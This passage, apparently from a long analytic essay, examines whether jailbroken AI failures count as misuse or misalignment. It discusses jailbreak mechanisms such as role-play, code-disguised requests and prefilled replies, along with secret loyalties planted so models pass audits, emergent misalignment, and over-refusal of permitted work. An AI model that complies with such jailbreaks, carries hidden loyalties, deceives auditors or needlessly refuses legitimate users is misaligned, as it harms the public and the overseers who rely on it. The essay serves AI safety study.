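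Christiano's definition supports the clerk. He uses "aligned" to describe an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant buys apples because she believes her employer likes them, when he prefers oranges. She is still aligned because she was trying to get him what he wanted. The 2021 definition also allows for this, since Askell and colleagues note that even a maximally aligned agent can fail because of a mistaken belief.

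In the variant where the model could not have recognised the lie, the objection succeeds because helping the man revealed no unintended tendency. The argument therefore applies only when the model had the relevant information.

The comparison fails in the variant where the model recognised the lie, because a clerk who knows that the caller is lying and sends the money anyway has not been conned.

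The hard case is the model that received the man's odd question about ransom but didn't connect it with his claim. He did deceive it, but a bank may reasonably complain about a clerk who sends money to anyone claiming to be from head office, and would want to train her out of the habit. If training left the model with a similar habit, the broad sense of misalignment covers it, even though the model's "motives" were fine. Christiano would probably call it a lack of ability, but he concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to AI systems. He also expects an aligned system to decide sensibly when to ask for clarification, and asking this man for his contract would have taken little effort.

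Anthropic's audit offers a way to separate the user's skill at deception from the model's readiness to believe false claims. If two models are given the same unverifiable claims and one accepts them more often, the difference must come from the models. Classifying the failure as misalignment still requires a judgment about how much doubt the developer wanted, because some of the people who say they have permission do have it.

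### A developer who never wanted refusals

Whether an answer counts as a failure depends on what the model was made to do. During development, Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, partly so that testers can measure the models' capabilities. Anthropic tested the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 on its ability to run an influence campaign. If that variant writes effective propaganda on request, it is doing what Anthropic made it to do, so the argument for misalignment fails at its first step.

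Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is the public version, with extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. A vetted biologist could therefore get an answer that the public version would block, and neither outcome would be evidence that the weights are misaligned. OpenAI also varies its intentions by user. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more when an account looks high-risk. An investigator applying the argument must therefore know what the developer wanted this model to do for this user.

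A reckless developer could avoid all misalignment of this kind by never asking for refusals, which some readers will find strange. But the fault would then lie with the developer, and calling it a training failure would obscure that. One could still call the model misaligned by taking society, rather than the developer, as the target of alignment. Askell and colleagues wrote that those who deploy an AI system have to take responsibility for how they define alignment.

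The objection rarely applies to the big public chatbots. OpenAI, for example, runs its harmful-request tests without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour.

### A word for every unwanted output

If "misalignment" covers any unintended tendency, it may be too broad to be useful. The ten failures that Guo and colleagues study include making claims that a source doesn't support and describing men and women differently in job references. In the 2021 paper, language models did much worse at predicting the last word of a passage when the passage had odd spacing and punctuation, and the paper suggests that even this gap might count as an alignment failure.

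Christiano accepts that a broader definition than his would be defensible. He prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. Calling a jailbroken chatbot "misaligned" in a newspaper may also make readers think of an AI that destroys humanity while pursuing a trivial goal.

Askell and colleagues defended a broad definition on the practical grounds that it prompts examiners to test a model in many different ways. Guo and colleagues' results show some of that benefit. Their detector, Jev, takes questions about a conversation and answers with probabilities. When they asked it one question built from a standard template, its median score across 31 benchmarks was 0.886, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every failure ranked above every non-failure. But each question named the behaviour to look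 for, so the result isn't evidence that sycophancy and harmful compliance have a common cause.

The critics are right that the label doesn't specify what caused the failure, but it does place a cause within the model. Calling the false tester's case misalignment implies that something the model learned contributed to the theft, that the model would therefore tend to help similar liars if nothing outside it intervened, and that better training could change this. Those claims could be false, as they are in the variant where the model could not have recognised the lie. To learn what the tendency is, researchers need finer categories, such as Peláez-González and colleagues' distinction between requests that alignment training never covered and requests where the model put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm.

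### Plain failures and jailbreaks

The argument for misalignment is strongest when the model fails to refuse an undisguised harmful request. If someone openly asks how to poison his neighbour and the model tells him, the question gave the model enough information to know it should refuse, so the attacker's skill can't explain the answer.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation. If such a reminder is enough to improve the model's answers, the model could presumably recognise at least some of those requests as harmful without it. This suggests that the failures came from the model's tendencies rather than from a lack of information or ability.

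Several steps are harder to establish when a user jailbreaks the model. Carlini and colleagues observe that for almost any neural network and any chosen behaviour, someone can construct an input that produces that behaviour, so finding one such input isn't enough to show misalignment. Some of these inputs are meaningless to a human reader, so the model may not have had the information to tell what the user was asking for.

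Repeated attempts also make a failure to refuse harder to classify. In one of its tests, OpenAI gives an attacker a budget of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying with each jailbreak attempt, independent of the others. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The model has only a very slight tendency to comply, and the attacker's persistence accounts for most of the result.

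Still, models' resistance to jailbreaks is partly learned. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. Some of the older model's failures were therefore avoidable. Complying with a role-play prompt that leaves the harmful request readable is close to a plain failure to refuse, much closer than being fooled by an image full of carefully computed noise. The false tester's case is also nearer to a plain failure, because he said exactly what he wanted to do and lied only about having permission.

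### Refusing too much

Over-refusal is the reverse error, in which a model declines a request that its developer wanted it to grant. For example, a security tester asks for help with a network she has permission to attack, and the model refuses and lectures her about crime. The argument for calling this misalignment is just as strong, because the developer intended the model to help people like her and trained it to do so, but it learned to refuse. Under the 2021 standard, the model has failed to be helpful. Anthropic's alignment chapter also has a section on "inappropriate uncooperative behavior" right after the one on misuse.

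A developer could eliminate failures to refuse by training a model to refuse everything, so a rate of harmful compliance means little without the rate of needless refusal. OpenAI plots the two rates together and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on earlier models on both.

As with harmful compliance, the developer's intention matters. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber filters and expects them to block some harmless work. If one of those filters blocks the honest tester, that is the result of a deliberate policy, though perhaps a bad one. It is misalignment if the model itself refuses to help her after training meant to make it help.

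Over-refusal is a problem for the view that failures to refuse are only misuse. When a model refuses an honest tester, she has misused nothing, so her case needs another category. But the model may have refused her and helped a thief for the same reason, which is that it learned the wrong way to tell them apart.

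## The case for dropping the distinction

The first two views treat misuse and misalignment as different things, but disagree about which of them a jailbreak is. A third view is that people who study AI risk should stop dividing it this way. Richard Ngo defended this view, as a provocation, in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a short talk based on research he had done at OpenAI. He said that the other speakers disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI risk, but that they all included misuse and misalignment.

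Ngo uses "misalignment" in the narrow sense of AI systems deciding by themselves to do bad things. The word has that sense in this section unless qualified.

### One order and a long night

When Ngo spoke, people mostly used AI systems as tools. He expected the systems to become agents, which carry out long tasks alone, and thought this would change what misuse looks like. A person misuses an agent by telling it to do something harmful. After that instruction, events may look just like those a misaligned agent would cause.

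Suppose the false tester has an agent instead of a chatbot. He tells it to make money from a certain company and leaves it running overnight. The agent finds a vulnerable server, copies the customer records and writes a ransom note. At another company, staff ask an agent to tidy up their backups. This agent developed a drive to acquire resources during training, and it too finds a vulnerable server, copies the records and writes a ransom note. An engineer watching either network would see the same activity and want to stop it in the same way.

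The thief also does less than he did with a chatbot. He chose neither the server nor the method, and the ransom may not have been his idea. His intention still started everything, but it explains less of what happened.

Grace (2020) found the categories unhelpful before Ngo did. *Misalignment and misuse* defined them by who wanted the bad outcome: the people involved (misuse), the AI but not its creators (misalignment), or nobody in power (accident). Grace described a scenario she thought likely, in which AI gives some people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they don't own or care about. Those people don't want the loss, the AI may not want it either, and nothing has malfunctioned. This scenario falls between the categories, and a mixed-cause harm falls into two of them at once, so the scheme classifies neither cleanly.

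### Shared defences

Ngo draws several parallels to argue that anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the technical work needed to prevent misalignment.

One argument for dropping the distinction is that developers can use many of the same tools to monitor for both problems, even though they look for misuse in what users ask for and misalignment in what the model does.

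Misuse and misalignment can also both involve hidden behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training, to be triggered later by a particular input. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well while concealing a different aim that nobody planted, and later starts to act on it. In both cases, researchers have to find the inputs that would radically change the model's behaviour.

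Ngo also compares jailbreaks with messages between AI systems. Some researchers worry that AI systems will pass each other hidden messages. Ngo sees this partly as a problem of whether one system can give another an input that leads it to do something bad. A jailbreak is such an input, but a human usually writes it.

Security researchers already work somewhat as Ngo recommends. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) study secret tampering with AI systems and list misaligned AI agents as a threat alongside nation states, insiders and terrorist organisations. They recommend securing the infrastructure on which developers build and run models, auditing the training data and the finished model, and monitoring the model in use to block harmful actions. Much of this work would be the same whether the intruder was a spy or a misaligned AI.

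But the remedies for misuse and misalignment overlap only partly. Checking customers' identities won't fix a model with a hidden aim, nor will a better training signal stop a thief who has already copied the weights. Google DeepMind separates misuse from misalignment because it expects them to need different mitigations. Ngo can accept that some remedies address only one of the two, but his claim is harder to defend if a remedy for one makes the other worse.

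### The misaligned coalition

Ngo argues that the size of a dangerous actor matters more for governance than whether it is human. His example is biological weapons. He thinks that states probably build the worst ones, and that in some cases they already have, though people usually discuss these weapons as a misuse problem, where a company releases a model openly and terrorists use it to build a weapon. A government that fears terrorists may want to restrict open models, but one that fears hostile states may want more of them, because they help defenders and a hostile state will have AI for attack anyway.

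The problem misalignment poses also depends on how widely a system is used. A misaligned system on one server is a different problem from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one used throughout a major military.

These examples show that neither label is enough to decide policy, but not that the boundary between them is in the wrong place. A government could keep both labels and also record the size of the actor, much as a doctor records both the type of a tumour and how far it has spread.

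Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that is trying to seize power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are examples. Either the humans or the AI systems might be in charge, and nobody might know which, but Ngo says the people trying to stop a coalition usually don't need to know.

Ngo would arrange coalitions by size. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI spreading too widely, and people who fear large ones worry about its concentration. He suspects that Democrats and Republicans will worry about different ends of this range, and he wants a frame that covers both before the field splits. The AI researcher David Krueger describes a similar pair of dangers in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He says that AI that serves its developers could lead to an extreme concentration of power, while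 AI that serves its users could lead to something like anarchy.

The coalition is a natural way to think about a coup, but it fits the false tester badly, because stealing customer records is not an attempt to seize power. Neither are most crimes that people commit with chatbots, or most ordinary chatbot faults, such as flattery. Ngo's proposal was about the threat from very advanced AI, and an incident database that used it would have no category for most of its entries.

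Even for a coup, it matters who is in charge once the authorities can act. Arresting a general who is directing a group of AI agents may end the attempt, but if the agents have been manipulating him, they may carry on without him.

### Krueger on negligence

In January 2023, more than a year before Ngo's talk, Krueger criticized the older pair of terms in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.) He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and without considering the harm to other people unless someone regulates it, as he thinks happens with any technology of this kind. He argues that calling the resulting disaster an accident excuses the developers, who should have known better, and some of whom almost certainly did.

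"Misuse" doesn't fit either, since it suggests that someone meant to cause the disaster and the technology worked as planned. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but Krueger thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. He therefore regards most existential risk from AI as structural, like climate change, which many people contribute to and hardly anyone intends.

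Krueger and Ngo both reject a pair of categories, but for nearly opposite reasons. Ngo thinks the two categories describe much the same events, while Krueger thinks they leave out the most important ones, in which people knowingly take risks with everyone else's lives. Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to using the words as a dichotomy.

Many of the replies defended "accident". John Wentworth said the word made him think of industrial accidents, where the risk was painfully obvious and nobody had dealt with it. Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's paper, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" was the word that implied nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but he worried that people who hear "accident" will ask developers to be more careful without noticing the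 incentives that push developers to be less careful.

Replacing "accident" with "misalignment" has since addressed part of Krueger's complaint, because the newer word doesn't suggest that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But it still directs attention to the model and away from the company that hurried to release it.

Steven Byrnes asked what Krueger would call a different distinction, which is whether the people who switched on a very capable AI system that kills everyone wanted that to happen. Byrnes needs words for this because newcomers tend to assume that he is talking about villains, even after he has told them many times that he isn't. Rob Bensinger broadened the test to cover lesser disasters by asking whether the developers intended the bad outcome.

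Bensinger also had a rule for cases that fit both categories. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align the system, the result counts as an accident, because his intentions don't matter if he can't get the AI to carry them out. This rule came before Ngo's argument, but it is also a good reply to it. Ngo says that misuse and misalignment differ only at the first step, but they may also differ at the last one, in who gets what they wanted. The would-be dictator rules the country if he controls the AI, but is as powerless as everyone else if he doesn't.

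The test is harder to apply to a commercial chatbot, because the people who switched it on don't know the person who gave the order. The company that runs the chatbot didn't want the person posing as a tester to steal anything, so by Bensinger's wording the theft was an accident. But the thief wanted it and succeeded, so by the reasoning behind Bensinger's rule for mixed cases it was misuse.

Intention is also less clear-cut than the test requires. Krueger asked whether Bensinger meant an outcome the developers sought or merely one they could have predicted. Byrnes himself gave a difficult case in which two countries each tell their AI systems to win a war, and between them the systems kill everyone. He wouldn't call that misuse or an accident. He eventually agreed that "accident vs misuse" was a bad dichotomy for this kind of risk, but maintained that it is usually fairly clear whether a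 system did what its designers wanted.

A commenter, zeshen, defended the old categories because each calls for different remedies, and used guns as a comparison. When an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop and kills someone, better safety procedures would have helped. School shootings call for laws and security, and wars call for better international relations. Krueger answered that AI is nothing like guns, and zeshen conceded that this was especially true of systems that pursue outcomes by themselves. Ngo's argument is about those systems, so whether to keep the categories depends on whether the remedies still differ once AI systems are agents.

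### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some remedies for misalignment make misuse worse. The very capable future systems they discuss would have to be fairly well aligned before anyone could use them to cause a catastrophe. Alignment techniques make such systems more predictable and useful to everyone, including people who want to cause harm.

Their first example is training from feedback, which developers use to make chat models helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness counteracts misuse, but training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to pass on dangerous information and to do so accurately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect that a model with little of either kind of training would be much less dangerous to begin with. They also note that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged the problem when they introduced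 constitutional AI, in which a language model supplies the feedback in place of people. This method makes it easier to train a model to behave however its creators intend.

Another example is representation engineering, in which researchers can alter a model's internal activations to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. The same procedure can also make the model less honest. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, so for now it is mainly available to designers and anyone who has the weights.

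They conclude that alignment does not lead to misuse by definition. A system aligned to a government gives no weight to anyone outside the government, and officials could use it to dominate those people. But nobody is left out if the system is aligned to every being whose interests count morally. The trade-off therefore depends on what alignment techniques do in practice, where someone can usually retrain a broadly aligned model to serve a narrower group.

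#### Static and dynamic alignment

It matters a great deal whether a system stays aligned with people when they change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use Green and Thornley's distinction between static and dynamic alignment. A system is *statically* aligned with A if its goals match A's current goals, regardless of what A wants later. It is *dynamically* aligned if its goals continue to match A's as A's goals change.

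Suppose a defence ministry builds a system to protect the country's elections, and the minister later decides to rig one. A statically aligned system keeps protecting the election, while a dynamically aligned one helps him rig it. Suppose instead that the ministry described the goal badly, and the system starts blocking lawful protests because they might disturb the vote. The minister can correct a dynamically aligned system by telling it what he wants now, but a statically aligned one keeps pursuing goals that nobody holds any more, and has become misaligned.

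Static alignment therefore leaves more risk of misalignment than dynamic alignment does, but less risk of misuse. Corrigibility involves the same tradeoff. Many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them, but this also allows people to repurpose them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether current methods produce dynamic or static alignment. Training a model to follow whatever instructions it receives looks dynamic, while training it on a fixed set of human preferences looks static.

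#### Users and designers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by users separately from misuse by designers. Users act from outside, by jailbreaking the model or looking for another gap in its defences. The two writers think some users are bound to have bad intentions, and they see no compelling reason to expect that companies will be able to stop them all. Some of these users are states with advanced skills.

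Designers do not need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model. Companies train some models to refuse harmful requests from anyone, including their own staff, but this protects the public only while the designers are decent or under effective control. A government might coerce them, and anyone who steals the weights can also retrain the model.

In the case of users, a more autonomous system might even be safer. If it were far more capable than people and had the goal of resisting misuse, it would probably succeed most of the time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that making such a system less of an agent would lower the risk of misalignment and raise the risk of misuse. This is awkward for Ngo, who expects the distinction to matter less as AI systems become agents. (They think the agents of their own day were especially easy to misuse, so the suggestion applies only to much more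 capable systems.)

#### Robustness as a possible way out

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether any approach avoids the trade-off, but they consider robustness research a good candidate for reducing it. This research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable on unusual inputs, including those designed by an attacker. If it succeeded completely, nobody could redirect the system with a cleverly worded prompt. Robustness research also doesn't aim to give the system any particular goals, so it may not lead directly to a misuse catastrophe.

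They add a caveat in a footnote, though it deserves more prominence. People could not redirect a perfectly robust system for good purposes either, so robustness would preserve any mistake its designers had made in choosing its goals. Static alignment has the same weakness. Robustness work may ease the trade-off now, while it is only partly successful, but run into it later as systems become more robust.

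They think many social measures would reduce both risks, including slowing down races between companies, requiring outside risk assessments, and making developers liable for harm. Releasing a model's weights, however, may reduce one risk and increase the other. It gives more people the chance to misuse the model and makes it harder to ensure that everyone runs an aligned version. But it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps a few people from having sole control of powerful AI.

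Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that the argument is speculative. It covers a few techniques and a kind of AI that did not exist when they wrote. Training today's chatbots to refuse to help thieves reduces both misuse and, in the broad sense, misalignment.

Corrigibility is still a difficult case for Ngo. Whether to make a system easy to correct depends on whether one is more afraid of the system or of the people who would correct it. Nobody can decide that without asking who is in charge, and the idea of a misaligned coalition was meant to make that question unnecessary. Part of the distinction is therefore still needed, though not a division of events into two separate categories. Ngo may be right that a security team can often treat two attacks alike while they are going on, but the people who design the system still have to weigh the two risks against each other.

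### A model with a secret loyalty

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company secretly has a model trained to help him seize power. The model works normally for customers, including government departments, while watching for chances to advance his plan.

Researchers call this a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as a model's undisclosed, deliberately caused tendency to advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal. The definition comes from a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Some loyalties affect the model's behavior only when a narrow trigger appears, while others would have the model judge every situation for itself.

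The usual definitions don't handle this case well. If "the developer" means the company, with its published rules and its unsuspecting staff, the case is both misuse and misalignment. The executive is using the model to cause harm against the company's intent, and the model is pursuing a goal that the company never gave it. If the developer is whoever decides how to train the model, that is the executive, and the case is neither misuse nor misalignment because the model does just what he intends.

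Ngo's frame fits much better. The executive and the model are a coalition trying to seize power, and an auditor who catches the model deceiving its users doesn't need to know at first whether it is doing so for the executive or for itself. Even the executive may not know. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts a coup with AI makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because that person has to trust the systems and can't easily use other people to control them.

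#### Planted and emergent goals

The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* examines what is new about secret loyalties, given that researchers have worried about AI with hidden goals for a decade. It separates a goal's origin (planted by someone or acquired by accident in training) from its content (loyalty to someone or another aim, such as survival).

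Loyalty can also emerge by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. A user couldn't have told from the answers whether anyone had arranged this behavior.

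The origin matters a great deal for prevention. A plotter has to interfere with the training process, so the company can restrict access, require several people to approve each change, and keep logs that may later reveal what he did. The prospect of losing his career and freedom may also deter him. None of this works against a goal that emerges by accident, since nobody put it there. But a plotter can study the company's audits and adjust his work until the model passes them, which an ordinary training process can't do.

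The plotter must also solve an alignment problem. He needs a model that is loyal to him, and if alignment is very hard, he will probably end up with one that has some other hidden goal, so he and the company's defenders can both lose. Better alignment techniques would make his task easier, which is the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. The difficulty may not deter him, since the essay suggests that many plotters might accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

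The content of the goal also matters. The model has to keep track of what its principal currently wants, so it is dynamically aligned with him while it deceives everyone else. Auditors might therefore impersonate him and see how the model responds. They can also work through a list of likely principals, which is shorter than the list of all possible goals.

The list has helped only somewhat so far. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of an open model to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions, then tested audits that examine only a model's behaviour. Auditors detected the loyalty more often when they knew which politician the model favoured, but detection stayed low overall.

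Some remedies address both human and model causes. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get their testing tools from someone other than the company being tested, which would limit the damage from a hidden goal however it arose. It also recommends that companies restrict their own executives' access to the training process, but this helps only if the danger comes from a person.

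Suppose an auditor finds that a model is loyal to its company's chief executive. If the loyalty emerged by accident, the executive may be best placed to help, by reporting it and paying to remove it. If he had it planted, telling him would give him time to hide the evidence. The auditor has to find out which it was before deciding whom to tell.

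## What research on jailbroken models shows

Part of the disagreement about jailbreaks is factual. The harm looks more like misalignment if the jailbreak exploits something the model already tends to do, and more like misuse if it deceives or disrupts a model that would otherwise have behaved well. Researchers can look for the difference inside the model, and they can compare jailbroken models with models that do harm unasked. Finding the same fault in both would strengthen the case for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

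"Misalignment" has the broad sense here, except in "emergent misalignment", which is researchers' own term for something closer to the narrow sense.

### Three early explanations

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attributed jailbreaks to two faults in safety training. One is competing objectives, in which a prompt leads the model to put helping ahead of avoiding harm. Peláez-González and colleagues give the example of a harmful request presented as an educational question. The other fault is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers fewer subjects and styles of writing than pre-training did. The model may then answer a request in an unfamiliar form because it never learned to refuse requests like it.

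Peláez-González and colleagues add a third fault, lack of robustness. Here the safety training covered the subject, but with too few examples, so a small change to the prompt can get past it. They don't test the three causes experimentally.

Some later results fit mismatched generalisation. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that disguises a request as a programming task. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 68.8% against the 70-billion-parameter version. The paper suggests that larger models comply more because they understand such prompts better. If so, the ability to understand disguised requests grew faster with model size than the ability to refuse them.

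Both faults that Wei describes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, lie in what the model learned, which favours the misalignment view. Competing objectives supports that view more strongly, because a model that puts helpfulness first may still have recognised the harm, whereas a model whose safety training failed to generalise may not have.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

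refusal direction = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions

In many open models, researchers could stop the model from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from its activations, and could make it refuse harmless ones by adding that direction. Chua and colleagues note that later work found a more complex structure, with separate parts for things like role-play.

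*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) challenged the common assumption that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness. In three open models, activations at the end of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while activations at the end of the formatting markers that follow the instruction grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Deleting the markers cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%.

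The researchers then checked that the harmfulness and refusal signals do different things. They gave a model a harmless instruction and asked whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so that direction seems to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of the request.

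A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it, which is a premise of the argument for misalignment. The experiment does not show how often this happens.

Qi and colleagues (2024) argued for a third explanation, that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A model that starts with an apology will go on to refuse, but if something makes it start differently, it tends to comply. Attacks that work by writing the start of the model's reply for it support this account. So does Chua and colleagues' finding that, in two of the three jailbreaks they studied, the refusal signal returned strongly but too late, when the model was already writing its harmful answer.

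But safety training also has deeper effects. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored each of a model's weights by how much it contributed to harmful replies, then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, sparing any that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks. The altered models went back to refusing even after the researchers had written the start of a harmful reply for them. Weights the researchers found using malware requests also mattered for hate speech.

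These weights were easier to separate from the rest in models with alignment training. The training had apparently reorganised how the models produce harmful text, as well as teaching them to refuse.

The shallowness that Qi and colleagues described is fairly good evidence for the misuse view, which treats refusal as one barrier among several. But refusal is a behavior the model learned, and the developer did not want it to be weak.

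### Emergent misalignment

The most useful comparison comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which was not mainly about jailbreaks. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity.

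Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. They called the second group "jailbroken", although training rather than a clever prompt had removed the refusals. The jailbroken models had learned to do harm when asked, while the insecure-code models gave harmful responses that nobody had asked for.

In one test question, a user says that he needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. A model that has only stopped refusing requests has no reason to mention crime, because the user didn't. It might suggest freelance work, and would help with a robbery only if he proposed one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) put this question to a GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting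 money.

#### Testing whether the two conditions are separate

If a lack of refusals caused emergent misalignment, a model that had never learned to refuse should have it too. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had such a model, a "helpful-only" GPT-4o trained without examples of refusal and then rewarded for answering every query.

Researchers tested a helpful-only model, which had no refusal training, on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The model scored 7% because of a few narrow areas, and was not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning it on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, about as much as the same fine-tuning did to the version with safety training. In these tests, training on bad advice produced emergent misalignment whether or not the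 model had learned to refuse, and a lack of refusal training alone did not produce it.

The separation isn't perfect. One of the narrow areas that contributed to the 7% was suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, who was not misusing the model. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers instead of showing it examples. This time the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so refusal training may give some protection.

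Orgad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing weights. Removing the weights behind harmful replies did not reduce the emergent misalignment that later fine-tuning caused, but removing another set, identified from models fine-tuned on bad advice, did. The models could still learn to give the bad advice itself, but it spread less to other subjects. Removing weights identified using one subject, such as medicine, often also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another, such as risky finance.

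These two lines of evidence are hard to explain if emergent misalignment is just a more severe loss of refusals. They are a reason to keep the distinction between misuse and misalignment in the narrow sense, at least when describing what is wrong with a model. A model that helps with crimes when asked has a different fault from one that suggests them unprompted, and fixing the first fault may not fix the second.

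#### Objections to the separation

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away alignment and lets older behaviour return. The study compared a base Qwen model with its aligned and emergently misaligned versions. The aligned version gave a harmful answer a very low probability, while the other two gave it similar, much higher probabilities. If this explanation is complete, jailbreaks and emergent misalignment might both undo the same training.

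The helpful-only model is a problem for a simple form of this account, since it lacked safety training and was still not broadly misaligned. But unlike a base model, it had been trained to be a useful assistant, and training on bad advice might undo that as well. The comparison in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* also used only one question and answer from the original research, so it is not strong evidence of a general pattern.

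Another objection is that the two conditions may share some characters. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Some of the misaligned reasoning models they studied mentioned such personas in their written reasoning, including "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak. A role-play jailbreak might therefore both suppress a refusal and bring out a character who would offer harmful ideas unprompted. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies emergent misalignment that comes from the text in a prompt, without fine-tuning. It notes that jailbreaks, by contrast, usually aim for an answer to one particular harmful request.

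Measurement is also a problem, because the original evaluation used only eight questions per model, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out. That study found that models learn the insecure-code task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early can avoid the misalignment. Larger tests have still found misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers asked 168 questions from outside the training subjects, eight times each. Models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

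Domingues and colleagues object to relying on a single overall rate of misalignment. They tested eight open models, fine-tuned on 13 datasets, for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and help with dangerous activities. Models with almost the same overall rate could have very different faults. For four of the behaviours, the scoring treats a refusal as an aligned answer, so a model that had merely stopped refusing could look more misaligned. They therefore measure refusal separately, and describe emergent misalignment as related to weakened refusal but distinct from it.

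The research applies only partly to the false tester. Betley's jailbroken models and OpenAI's helpful-only model comply because of how people trained them, whereas he used an ordinary model and only typed a lie. The research is good evidence that a model can help criminals without having a malicious character, which supports the misuse view against anyone who infers bad goals from a jailbreak. It does not show whether his chatbot had a learned tendency to help people it should have refused.

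### What a jailbreak costs in ability

If a jailbreak works by damaging the model, the answers should get worse. This is hard to check with real harmful requests, because judging a bomb design takes an expert, and nobody knows how well the model would have done without its safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse ordinary questions about biology and mathematics. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers, and compared the accuracy with what the original model had achieved:

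jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

They counted only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a failed attack would not look like lost ability.

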